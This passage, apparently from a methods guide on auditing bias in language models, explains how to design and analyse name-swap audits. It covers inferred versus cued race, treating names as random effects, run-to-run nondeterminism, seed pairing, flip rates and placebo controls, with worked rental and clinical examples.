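If a model responds to race, its answers should depend on the race it infers, whatever the researcher intended. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with a regression for each model and task. Leaving out the terms for unknown and missing race, it has the form

answer = question effect + a × (inferred Black) + b × (cued Black) + c × (reading grade)

The question effect restricts the comparison to versions of the same question. The reading grade estimates text difficulty from word and sentence length, which differ between cues. The coefficient a is the difference in answers between prompts the model classified as Black and those it classified as White, with the other terms held fixed. The coefficient b is the corresponding difference between prompts the researchers intended to signal Black and those they intended to signal White.

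| Model | Task | Inferred Black (a) | Cued Black (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | "Yes" to seeing a doctor | +5.0 points | +0.4 points |
| | "Yes" to illegal treatment | +4.2 points | −1.5 points |
| | Salary | +$427 | +$164 |
| OLMo2-7B | "Yes" to seeing a doctor | −0.8 points | 0.0 points |
| | "Yes" to illegal treatment | +4.8 points | +0.2 points |
| | Salary | +$339 | +$150 |
| GPT-5.2 | "Yes" to seeing a doctor | 0.0 points | +1.3 points |
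| | "Yes" to illegal treatment | −0.4 points | −1.0 points |
| | Salary | +$1,239 | +$238 |

Inferred race had a statistically significant effect in seven of the nine rows, and in all seven it was larger than the effect of cued race. The two exceptions were GPT-5.2's medical and legal advice, so the pattern is weakest in the newest model.

The regression can't show that the inference caused the answer. The researchers assigned the cues but not the inferred race, and the names that models classify as Black may also differ from the rest in frequency or social class. When Tonneau and colleagues added five more measures of the text to the regression, such as length and politeness, the estimated effect for LLaMA's legal advice fell from about 4 points to 0.4. A cue can also change answers without a stated inference about race. OLMo2 never classified the writer of a dialect prompt as Black, yet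 it recommended salaries about 8% lower for the dialect version.

### When cues disagree

For each of the nine combinations of task and model, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02, meaning that the model told Black users their treatment was illegal about 4% less often than White users under one cue and about 2% more often under another.

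Some of these reversals are smaller than they sound. The ratios for GPT-5.2's salary advice ranged from 0.999 under one cue, which is practically no difference, to 1.018 under another, which is a small one. The dialect comparison sets the Black dialect against the original question in standard English, with no White dialect included, so it mixes the effect of race with that of nonstandard grammar.

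Other researchers have also found that the cue changes the conclusion. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues on seven models, testing for differences by race, gender or age in 24 combinations of task and trait. Names in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation, produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24 combinations, real chat histories in 9, and explicit statements in the user's own message in 20. The cue's position may account for part of this contrast, and a user who states their race may seem to be asking for tailored advice. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models showed less measured bias in moral decisions when names replaced explicit labels.

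### What follows for studies that use names

A study that finds no gap between Black and White names may have used a cue too weak to reveal one. If names affect answers only through the race the model infers, then

gap = effect of inferred race × (share of Black names read as Black − share of White names read as Black)

With names chosen from Elder and Hayes's ratings, LLaMA classified the user as Black in about 4.9% of prompts with Black names and about 1.7% of those with White names. If it treated users it classified as Black 5 points worse, the gap between the names would be only 5 × 0.032 = 0.16 points, which most audits would miss. The calculation assumes that the model's stated inferences match the ones it actually makes, so it illustrates the problem but can't be used to correct a real result.

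The null result can still be correct for some purposes. If a deployed system sees only a first name, a gap near zero means the name makes little difference there. That result doesn't show that the model would treat a user the same after learning their race or reading a message in African American English. A gap found with names may also shrink, grow or reverse when race is signaled by another cue.

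Tonneau and colleagues caution that a model's answer about a user's race is not a direct view of its internal state, because the associations it reports may differ from the ones it uses. They tested only Black and White Americans and two genders, required one-word or one-number answers, and turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to save money. The results may differ for longer answers or for models that reason first.

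An auditor can make a null result more informative by repeating the study with an explicit label, which in the rental audit would mean adding the applicant's race to each file. If the label produces a gap and the names don't, the names may be too weak a signal of race, though the model may also react to the label itself. If neither produces a gap, the charity has better grounds to conclude that race makes little difference to these decisions, unless the label made the model less likely than usual to treat applicants differently by race.

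## Names as a sample from a larger population of names

A researcher who compares Emily and Greg with Lakisha and Jamal usually wants to draw a conclusion about White and Black names in general, so the four names are a sample of the many that could have been used. A different sample would give a somewhat different gap between the groups, even with the same model and cases, and the usual standard error leaves out this variation.

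The housing charity ran every prompt 100 times and got an interval of 4 to 6 points, which is right for the twenty names on its list. But suppose approval rates for individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 6 points. The interval for names in general then runs from about −0.7 to +10.7 points, so the charity can't rule out a gap of zero.

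### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists met this problem decades ago in experiments with words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964. Two experimenters study a task such as typing words. One believes that people do better with nouns than with verbs, the other believes the opposite, and in fact there is no difference. Each draws up a list of nouns and verbs and tests many people on it. The first list happens to contain easy nouns and the second easy verbs, so each experimenter gets a statistically significant result in favor of their own theory. Both results would replicate with new participants and the same lists, because they are true of the listed words, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

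The psychologist Herbert Clark named the mistake in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. An effect is fixed if the conclusion covers only the items in the study, and random if those items are a sample from a larger population. Psychologists already treated their participants as a sample, but many treated their words as fixed.

Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, illustrate the consequences with a deliberately meaningless example. Many laboratories each choose some photographs of houses and landscapes and ask people to press a key when they see a landscape. Each laboratory then compares reaction times for photographs whose file size is an even number of bytes with those for photographs whose file size is odd. By chance, one kind will be slightly easier to recognize in any given set. With enough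 participants, nearly every laboratory would find a significant difference, but half would find faster reactions to even-sized photographs and half to odd-sized ones.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, applied the argument to social psychology, where researchers often use pictures of particular Black and White people to represent the two groups. Frossard and Renaud cite the paper's finding that the false positive rate can rise to 100% as the number of participants grows. Extra runs of the same prompt have the same effect in an audit of a language model, and they cost almost nothing.

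Ball and colleagues examined claims about the abilities of GPT-4, now an old model, for this fallacy. They asked it to count how often a word appeared in a list, 500 times for each version of the task. With 20-item lists of "mango" and "peach", 48.2% of the answers were correct, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 points. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when the words were "airedale" and "aspidistra", and rose to 76.2% when the question came after the fruit list instead of before it. Both figures are far outside the margin, although the choice of words made no detectable difference with ten-item lists. The 48.2% therefore applies only to lists of "mango" and "peach" with that wording of the prompt, and not to counting in general. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound when there are other sources of variation.

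### The variance of a group gap

Take a model that gives each applicant a numerical score, and an audit with k names per group and m independent answers per name. Each score is a sum:

score = group average + name effect + residual

The name effect is the difference between a name's long-run average and its group's average, and it varies across names with standard deviation s_name. The residual varies from one answer to the next, with standard deviation s_res.

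Averaging m answers about one name divides the residual variance by m but leaves the name effect as it was, so a name's average has variance s_name² + s_res²/m. Averaging over k names divides this by k. The gap is the difference between two such group averages, and the variances of independent averages add up, which gives

variance of the gap = 2 × (s_name²/k + s_res²/(km))

The naive formula treats every answer as independent, so in effect it keeps only the second term. That term shrinks as the researcher collects more answers, because km is the number of answers per group, but the first term shrinks only when the researcher adds more names.

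Now let s_name be 0.1 and s_res be 1, so that differences between names make up about 1% of the variance in scores. With 4 names per group and 1,000 answers per name, the naive standard error is √(2/4,000) = 0.022. The correct one is √(2 × (0.01/4 + 1/4,000)) = 0.074. Under the naive test, a gap counts as significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 × 0.022 = 0.044 from zero. If the two groups of names do not differ in the wider population, this happens in about 55% of studies instead of the intended 5%.

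The table shows what happens with four names per group as the number of answers grows.

| Answers per name | Naive standard error | Correct standard error | False alarms in a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.235 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.074 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.071 | 85% |

Increasing the number of answers per name from 1,000 to 10,000 barely improves the estimate, but it makes the naive analysis look three times as precise. A better use of the original 8,000 requests is 40 names per group with 100 answers each, which lowers the correct standard error from 0.074 to 0.032.

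Adding more names doesn't fix the naive formula, however. The correct variance is 1 + m × s_name²/s_res² times the naive one, and this ratio doesn't depend on the number of names, k. With 40 names and 100 answers each, the naive test would still give false alarms 17% of the time.

### Counting names in the analysis

The simplest correction is to reduce each name to a single number before testing anything. Imagine that the charity had used four names per group and collected 1,000 answers for each, with these invented results:

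| White names | "Yes" | Black names | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 64% | Lakisha | 60% |
| Greg | 62% | Jamal | 60% |
| Anne | 61% | Keisha | 59% |
| Brad | 61% | Darnell | 49% |
| Average | 62% | Average | 57% |

Treating all 8,000 answers as independent gives the 5-point gap a standard error of 1.1 points and a p-value of about five in a million. A t-test, which compares the averages of two small sets of numbers, gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a p-value of about 0.12 when applied to the eight percentages. The charity has very good evidence that the model treats these two lists differently, but weak evidence that it treats Black and White names differently in general.

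Averaging by name works well when every name appears with the same files, because the differences between files then cancel out. It doesn't show whether the gap would be the same with other files. The solution that Judd and colleagues proposed, a mixed model with crossed random effects, deals with both kinds of sample at once. ("Mixed" means that it contains fixed and random effects, and "crossed" that names and files appear in combination with each other.) For the rental audit, a basic version is

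answer = overall average + group gap + name effect + file effect + residual

The software estimates how much names and files vary and widens the interval for the group gap accordingly. It also works with an incomplete design, in which some names appear with only some of the files. For yes-or-no answers, Baayen's *Statistics in Psycholinguistics* recommends a logistic version, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

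This basic version assumes that the gap is the same in every file. If it isn't, the model also needs a random slope, a term that lets the gap vary from file to file. Frossard and Renaud mention a 2015 study of makeup preferences and hormone levels whose authors retracted it solely because they had left out terms of this kind, which seriously altered the significance of the main result. Adding every possible term isn't safe either. In Frossard and Renaud's simulations, models gave unreliable p-values when their random part was too simple or too complex.

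Clustered standard errors are a third option. The researcher keeps the ordinary estimate of the gap but calculates its standard error from each name's combined deviations, so that 1,000 similar answers about Darnell don't count as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Gao and colleagues clustered by job posting in their fourteen-model hiring audit, which allows for similarities between answers about the same posting but not between answers about the same name. A researcher who wants to generalize over both postings and names can cluster on both.

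Whichever method the charity chooses, it should also recalculate the gap with each name left out in turn. Leaving out Darnell reduces the gap from 5 points to 2.3, while leaving out any other name gives a gap between 4.3 and 6 points. More than half of the gap comes from one name, for reasons that might be unrelated to race. This check doesn't justify excluding Darnell from the analysis. The other seven names are so consistent that the smaller gap would just pass the 5% significance threshold, so a researcher who dropped Darnell after seeing the data could turn a null result into a significant one.

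### Two audits that test names instead of answers

The naive formula can mislead most in the largest audits. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected about 1.9 billion data points from sixteen open models. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into sentences that contain enough evidence for the right answer. In one, X announces an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for verification. A model should label this "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. Each task had about 1,000 such sentences, in three languages and with four versions of the instructions.

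Elbouanani and colleagues compare male and female politicians using 784 million predictions, so almost any difference would be significant if each prediction counted as an observation. They therefore average the scores for each entity before testing, which makes the sample size the number of entities, fewer than a thousand in this comparison. The models rated women significantly more favorably, and the gap was large, at about one standard deviation of the differences between politicians.

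Gender and party can still be confounded when the name is the unit of analysis. About 39% of the women on the list belong to the left or far left, compared with 22% of the men, and the models also favored left-wing politicians, so some of the apparent effect of gender could come from party. The tests also treat the sentences as fixed, which matters less with about 1,000 sentences per task than it would with ten.

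Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, used a much smaller sample of names. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much. The founders' names came from six origin groups, including White American, French and Roma, with three male and three female names per group, or 36 in all. Each run of a model produced 5,400 answers. Facchini clusters the tests by name and acknowledges that three names per gender in each group is a small number, and that nobody checked how readers perceive them.

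In the first run of GPT-4.1, the average investments for individual names of the same origin and gender had a standard deviation of €4,643. Random variation between answers alone would have produced about €2,677. The observed variance was therefore three times as large, so a standard error that ignored names would be too small by a factor of about 1.7 in comparisons between groups of names. With 150 answers per name, this implies that s_name was roughly 0.12 times s_res, close to the 0.1 in the worked example.

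Clustering by name changed some of Facchini's conclusions. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with White American names. A year later, under the same model identifier, the gap was zero. The p-value for this change, corrected for multiple comparisons, was below 0.001 when every answer counted separately and 0.131 when answers were clustered by name.

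Leaving out a single name moved the estimated effect of origin by as much as 0.19 standard deviations, and in 13 of 16 runs it reversed at least one effect. The reversed effects were all small, at most 0.10 standard deviations. Even clustering by full name may understate the uncertainty, because each group of six names has only three surnames. This clustering treats Marie Martin and Jean Martin as independent, but a model's associations with "Martin" would affect both.

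The same audit also varied the founder's university, and the problem affects this comparison much less. Every name appeared with both an elite university and a less prestigious one, so whatever a model associates with the name affects both conditions equally. In 14 of the 16 runs, the elite university raised the average investment for at least 34 of the 36 names. An auditor can't do the same for race, because the same name can't signal a Black founder in some prompts and a White founder in others.

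### Objections to treating names as random

A researcher who claims only that a model treats these eight names differently doesn't need to allow for other names. This narrow claim is sometimes enough. One reliable difference between Emily and Lakisha shows that a model doesn't ignore names, and a company with a fixed list of clients may care only about the names on it. But Wolsiefer, writing about psychological tests of implicit attitudes, points out that results from an analysis that makes no allowance for other items carry over to new participants only if they see exactly the same items. Few audits limit their titles and conclusions to the names they tested.

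A claim limited to the names tested also leaves the cause of the gap largely unexplained. Wells and Windschitl (1999) stress in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using too few items can undermine the interpretation of a result as well as its generality. A repeatable difference between a few names may still be due to the age or class those names suggest.

Others object that researchers pick the most distinctive names rather than drawing them at random, so a statistical model that treats the names as a random sample is wrong. Frossard and Renaud reply that a random effect doesn't require strictly random selection, only that the researcher could have used other items and wants the conclusion to cover them. Psychologists also treat participants as a random effect, though they don't recruit them at random from all of humanity.

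I think this reply works for one kind of generalization only.

 It covers other distinctively Black names, which someone could have chosen by the same rule, but not names like Michael.

Psycholinguists have raised a related objection. According to Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argue in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* that the simpler analysis is good enough when researchers match their items carefully or use every item in every condition, as they often do, because this removes much of the chance difference between conditions. Pairing every name with every rental file puts every file in every condition, but names can only be matched. Choosing White and Black names of similar perceived age and popularity removes some of the chance difference between the lists, but not the part that comes from associations nobody has measured.

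The corrected tests can also miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, simulated several tests and found that those ignoring one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate. But the tests that allowed for variation in both participants and items were very conservative when items varied little. Names may sometimes vary little too, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in their audit. An auditor should therefore estimate and report the variation between names rather than assume it is large or zero.

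The standard deviation between names is hard to estimate from only a few names. With four names per group, the estimate can easily be less than half the true value or one and a half times as large. The t-test accounts for this by using a threshold of 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96. Applying 1.96 to the eight name averages would give false alarms about 10% of the time.

Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters, so Facchini uses a wild cluster bootstrap. The software starts from a model of the data with no effect, then flips a coin for each name to decide whether to reverse the sign of all that name's deviations from the model. It then recalculates the test statistic. Facchini's comparison of the two years repeats this process 1,999 times. The p-value is the share of these artificial results that are at least as extreme as the real one.

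Such methods make the p-value more trustworthy, but they can't make up for having too few names. A simple permutation test, which reshuffles the names between the two groups, shows this limit. Six names can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every White name scores higher than every Black name, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. With four names per group the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03, and with ten it is about 0.00001.

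## Variation between runs of the same prompt

Suppose the housing charity sends the model Emily Walsh's rental file twice and gets "yes" the first time and "no" the second. If the second copy had carried the name Lakisha Washington, the charity might have attributed the different answer to the name.

Most variation between runs of the same prompt comes from sampling. The model gives every possible next token a score, and at temperature T the software makes each token's probability proportional to exp(score/T). Lowering the temperature therefore makes the most likely token even more likely. If "yes" has a probability of 0.62 at temperature 1 and "no" is the only alternative, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.73 at temperature 0.5. Auditors can't always choose the temperature. GPT-5, for example, doesn't let users set it (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

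### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still change slightly between runs. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 gives 1,240.

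A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, which He cites against the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same batching problem in SGLang, a program for running models, and adds caching as another cause.

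Horace He requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

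The same prompt can also produce different outputs on different hardware, even at temperature 0. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the most probable next word was "know" in one run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"). With the usual 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The two models that answered without long reasoning varied by only about 2 points on the same test, probably because rounding errors have more chances to change a word in a long text. A one-word "yes" or "no" should change only when the two are almost equally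 probable.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran eight tasks ten times each on five older models, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of navigation questions but only 50% of college mathematics questions. The smallest model's answers were fully repeatable when the researchers ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, which fits He's explanation.

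Providers also change models without changing their names, which may be why Facchini's gap for French founders disappeared within a year. An auditor who tests all the White names on Monday and all the Black names on Friday could mistake such a change for an effect of race. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend sending the requests for all conditions in random order and recording the time of each one.

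### What a flip rate measures

Let p be the probability of "yes" for a file under one name and q the probability under another. If the charity runs each version once, the answers differ when the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs under the first name differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs under the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two instability floors is

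average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the floor from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)².

Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.5 under one name and 0.6 under another. Changing the name flips the answer in 50% of pairs, and rerunning the same prompts flips it in 49%, so a ten-point gap in approvals adds only one point to the flip rate. With 1,000 pairs, the flip rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too large to detect that excess. The gap in approval rates has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a ten-point gap would be obvious.

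A flip rate close to the floor is therefore not evidence that names have no effect, as Bellibatlu and colleagues stress in deriving this result. They also warn against measuring the floor with only one of the names. Suppose the model answers "yes" 60% of the time with the first name and 70% with the second. The expected flip rate between the names is 46%, but the floor for the first name alone is 48%, so changing the name would seem to make the model more consistent.

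McNemar's test is signed, so it avoids the squaring. It discards the pairs with matching answers and checks whether the remaining pairs split more unevenly than chance would explain. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases in which one condition raised the probability of "yes" by up to 10 percentage points. The test detected the effect in 94% of these audits, although the average flip rate was only 12.2% against a floor of 11.5%. When the effect was positive in half the cases and negative in the other half, the test detected it only 5% of the time. An auditor has to run each case repeatedly under both names to find effects that cancel like this.

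### Instability floors in clinical agents

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often decisions change between runs of the same prompt using FairMedAgent, their software for auditing AI agents that make a series of medical decisions. The agent assesses how urgent a case is, orders tests, reads the results, decides on admission, prescribes and writes up the case. The researchers ran sixteen invented cases ten times each without changing the prompts. Ten runs make 45 pairs per case, so six yes-or-no decisions across sixteen cases give 4,320 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions differed in 374 of them, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

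The floor was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, 2.5% for prescribing an opioid, 7.5% for a referral, 7.6% for rating a case as highly urgent and 14.2% for hospital admission. It was highest, at 17.9%, for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for that decision, so it may have been too vague to produce a stable answer. Most of the instability came from a few borderline decisions. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

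Five other models had floors between 2.5% and 23.7%. The researchers also tested four of the six models at temperature 0, along with gpt-oss-20b, a model outside the main comparison.

| Model | Floor with normal sampling | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
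| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on a provider's server | 10.0% | 2.4% |

Neither size nor developer explains the order, since the two smallest models of known size have the lowest and highest floors. The models also ran at different default settings, and the settings for the two Claude models are unknown, so the table doesn't show which model is inherently most stable. An auditor has to measure the floor for the system under test and separately for each decision.

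In a small pilot with four cases and one run for each description of the patient, repeating the original description changed 5 of 24 decisions. Five descriptions that changed some combination of the patient's race, sex, insurance and English proficiency altered between 0 and 6 decisions. Without the repeat, a researcher might have taken the 6 changes for a Black woman on Medicaid as evidence of bias. The researchers claim no disparity, partly because they later found that one step of the original prompt had different wording.

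These floors may not apply to simpler audits, because the agent's later decisions depend on its earlier ones and random differences can build up. The prompts also described patients with explicit labels instead of names. Sixteen cases is a small sample, and in an earlier version with only four, Haiku's floor was 13.6%.

### Estimating probabilities instead of single answers

The direct remedy is to run each prompt several times and use the share of "yes" answers to estimate the probability of a "yes". With 100 runs, the estimate for Emily Walsh's file has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Taking a majority vote instead makes the answers more stable, but it tests a different system, one that decides by vote. It also leaves much of the instability in place. Voting over five runs lowered Haiku's floor only from 8.7% to 5.3%.

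If the provider reveals token probabilities, the charity can read the 0.62 directly from a single request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this where possible because it removes the sampling variation. The method works when the answer is the first token, but not when the model reasons first, because the probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning, which varies between runs.

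Long answers need a different measure. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, split each answer into claims and check how many of them another answer supports. They then test whether answers for two groups differ more than answers within the same group, which allows for random variation. But with ten answers per group, their test treats 190 similarity scores as independent when they come from only 20 answers, so it probably overstates the evidence.

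### Pairing runs on the same seed

A random seed fixes the sequence of random draws, so an auditor can use the same draws for both names. For example, the software might draw a number u between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if u is below the probability of "yes". If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 and both names get the same u, the answers differ only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The flip rate is then 10%, the same as the gap, compared with 50% with independent draws. Each name still gets its usual share of "yes" answers, so the expected gap doesn't change. But the variance of the difference in each pair falls from 0.49 to 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09, so the charity needs less than a fifth as many runs for the same precision on that file.

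Many samplers use the Gumbel-max method, which adds random noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest total. With two possible answers, sharing this noise has the same effect as sharing u. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves that sharing the noise reduces the variance in this case, and reports that it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75% on standard benchmarks. The paper compares different models on the same prompt, but the reasoning also applies to one model and two names. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same method to look for bias.

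Sharing a seed helps less reliably in practice. In their audit of pain care, Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's identity flipped answers a median of 0.89 times as often with a shared seed as with different seeds. Eleven of the 22 setups that accepted a seed showed no benefit, including all those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. This is probably because the same random draws apply to different words once two lines of reasoning diverge.

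Pairing prompts by seed also changes which floor is the right comparison. When Young and Matthews stated the patient's race and sex, Gemma 3 12B changed its opioid decision in 17.9% of reruns of the same prompt with a new seed. When both the patient's identity and the seed changed, the rate was 19.3%, slightly above that floor. When the identity changed but the seed stayed the same, the rate was only 5.7%. This last rate isn't comparable to the 17.9% floor, which includes variation from changing the seed.

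The seed should be the same across names but different for each file. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that giving every question in a run the same seed made the answers correlated, because a draw that favors "B" in one question favors it in others too. If all twenty rental files shared a seed, the same draw could produce "yes" in many of them, and the audit would have fewer independent observations than it appeared to.

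A shared seed controls only the randomness in the output. Changing the name still changes the text of the prompt, and *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends handling that separately with a paraphrase baseline.

### Why one run at temperature 0 isn't enough

Some auditors avoid repeated runs by setting the temperature to 0. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does this so that any change in the answer comes from the added patient details rather than sampling noise. But at temperature 0, the answer shows only which option is more probable. As in the first rental example, a small change in probability can therefore go undetected or look like a complete reversal. Repeating the run doesn't help, because it returns the same answer.

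Miller calculates that if the probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cases, rounding them this way triples the variance between cases, from 1/12 to 1/4. If they are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, rounding also raises the average from 67% to 75%. Temperature 0 is the right setting for auditing a system that runs at temperature 0, but if the system samples its answers, the audit measures behavior that users won't see.

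### Why more runs can't replace more cases or names

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. In Miller's first example, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the researcher chose.

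The same limit applies to a gap between names. Suppose each rental file has a "yes" probability near 60%, and the true gap varies between files with a standard deviation of 10 points. Leaving aside differences between individual names, the charity's twenty names would give these results:

| Files | Runs per prompt | Total requests | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 400 | 5.4 points |
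| 20 | 10 | 4,000 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 100 | 40,000 | 2.3 points |
| 200 | 1 | 4,000 | 1.7 points |

Running two hundred files once each gives a more precise estimate than running twenty files a hundred times each, and takes a tenth as many runs. Adding names likewise improves precision more than repeating runs with the same names, as in the earlier example with 8,000 requests.

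## Placebo swaps and paraphrases as the standard of comparison

Rerunning a prompt shows how often the answer changes when the text stays the same. But changing a name changes the text, and language models sometimes react to edits that shouldn't matter, such as a synonym or an extra word. If replacing Emily with Lakisha changes far more answers than a rerun does, the cause could be race or the model's sensitivity to almost any edit. To tell these apart, an auditor can make an edit that shouldn't matter and measure how much the answers change.

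### Four reference conditions

An auditor can compare a name effect with four things, and each comparison rules out a different explanation. The examples come from the invented rental audit.

| Reference condition | Example | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Emily's file, sent twice | Answers vary at random | Any edit would have this effect |
| Same-group name swap | Emily becomes Anne | Any new name would have this effect | The two groups of names also differ in class, age or frequency |
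| Irrelevant detail | The viewing moves from 2 pm to 3 pm | Any small edit would have this effect | Any new name would have this effect |
| Paraphrase | "Steady income" becomes "regular income" | Ordinary rewording would have this effect | Any new name would have this effect |

In a name study, the same-group swap is the control closest to the cross-group swap, because both replace one name with another in the same place. A study can combine several controls. FairMedAgent, the auditing software from Bellibatlu and colleagues, offers an identical rerun, a sham attribute and a rare word as controls.

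Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same point in multiple-choice questions from bias tests. They then measured the change in F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, for five models. On average, "Black" raised the score by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The effect of "Black" is therefore too large to be explained by the insertion of a word alone. The evidence for "White" is weaker, and for GPT-5-mini, "standing" moved the score more than twice as far as "White" did. For the two Qwen models, none of the three words made much difference. "Standing" is only one irrelevant word, and another might have a larger effect.

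Leaving out such a control can produce a false finding. Older bias tests counted a model as biased if it preferred the stereotypical word in more than half of the test sentences. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) replaced the stereotyped groups with control groups to which the stereotypes mostly don't apply. In many sentences, the models preferred the stereotypical word at least as strongly for the control groups.

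### Same-group swaps in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews ran a same-group swap on their emergency cases with two of the five models. They replaced each patient's first name with another from the same race and gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, and changed nothing else. They also tested changing the gender words but not the name, and a "blind" version without name, age or gender. Blinding makes the two versions of a case identical, so comparing them works as a rerun.

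As before, a ratio above 1 means that the model rated the woman less urgent than the man more often than the reverse. For the same-group swap, the ratio shows only whether flips went in one direction more often than the other.

| What changed | DeepSeek-V3.1 flips | Ratio | Gemini-3-Flash flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender words only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
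| Name only, same group | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |
| Nothing (blind version) | 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.22 |

Even at temperature 0, DeepSeek changed its urgency rating about as often when a case was repeated unchanged as when the patient's name and gender were changed. The evidence of gender bias is therefore in the direction of the flips, not their frequency. When both name and gender changed, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man as less urgent in 3.8%, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. When only the name changed within a group, or nothing changed, the flips were almost evenly balanced.

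Nemotron-3-Super had the highest flip rate in the study for gender pairs, 43.8%, but it flipped in 63.5% of the identical blind pairs, so most of its flips in the gender pairs probably have nothing to do with gender. The blind prompts are shorter than the originals, though, so the model's answers to them may be somewhat more or less stable.

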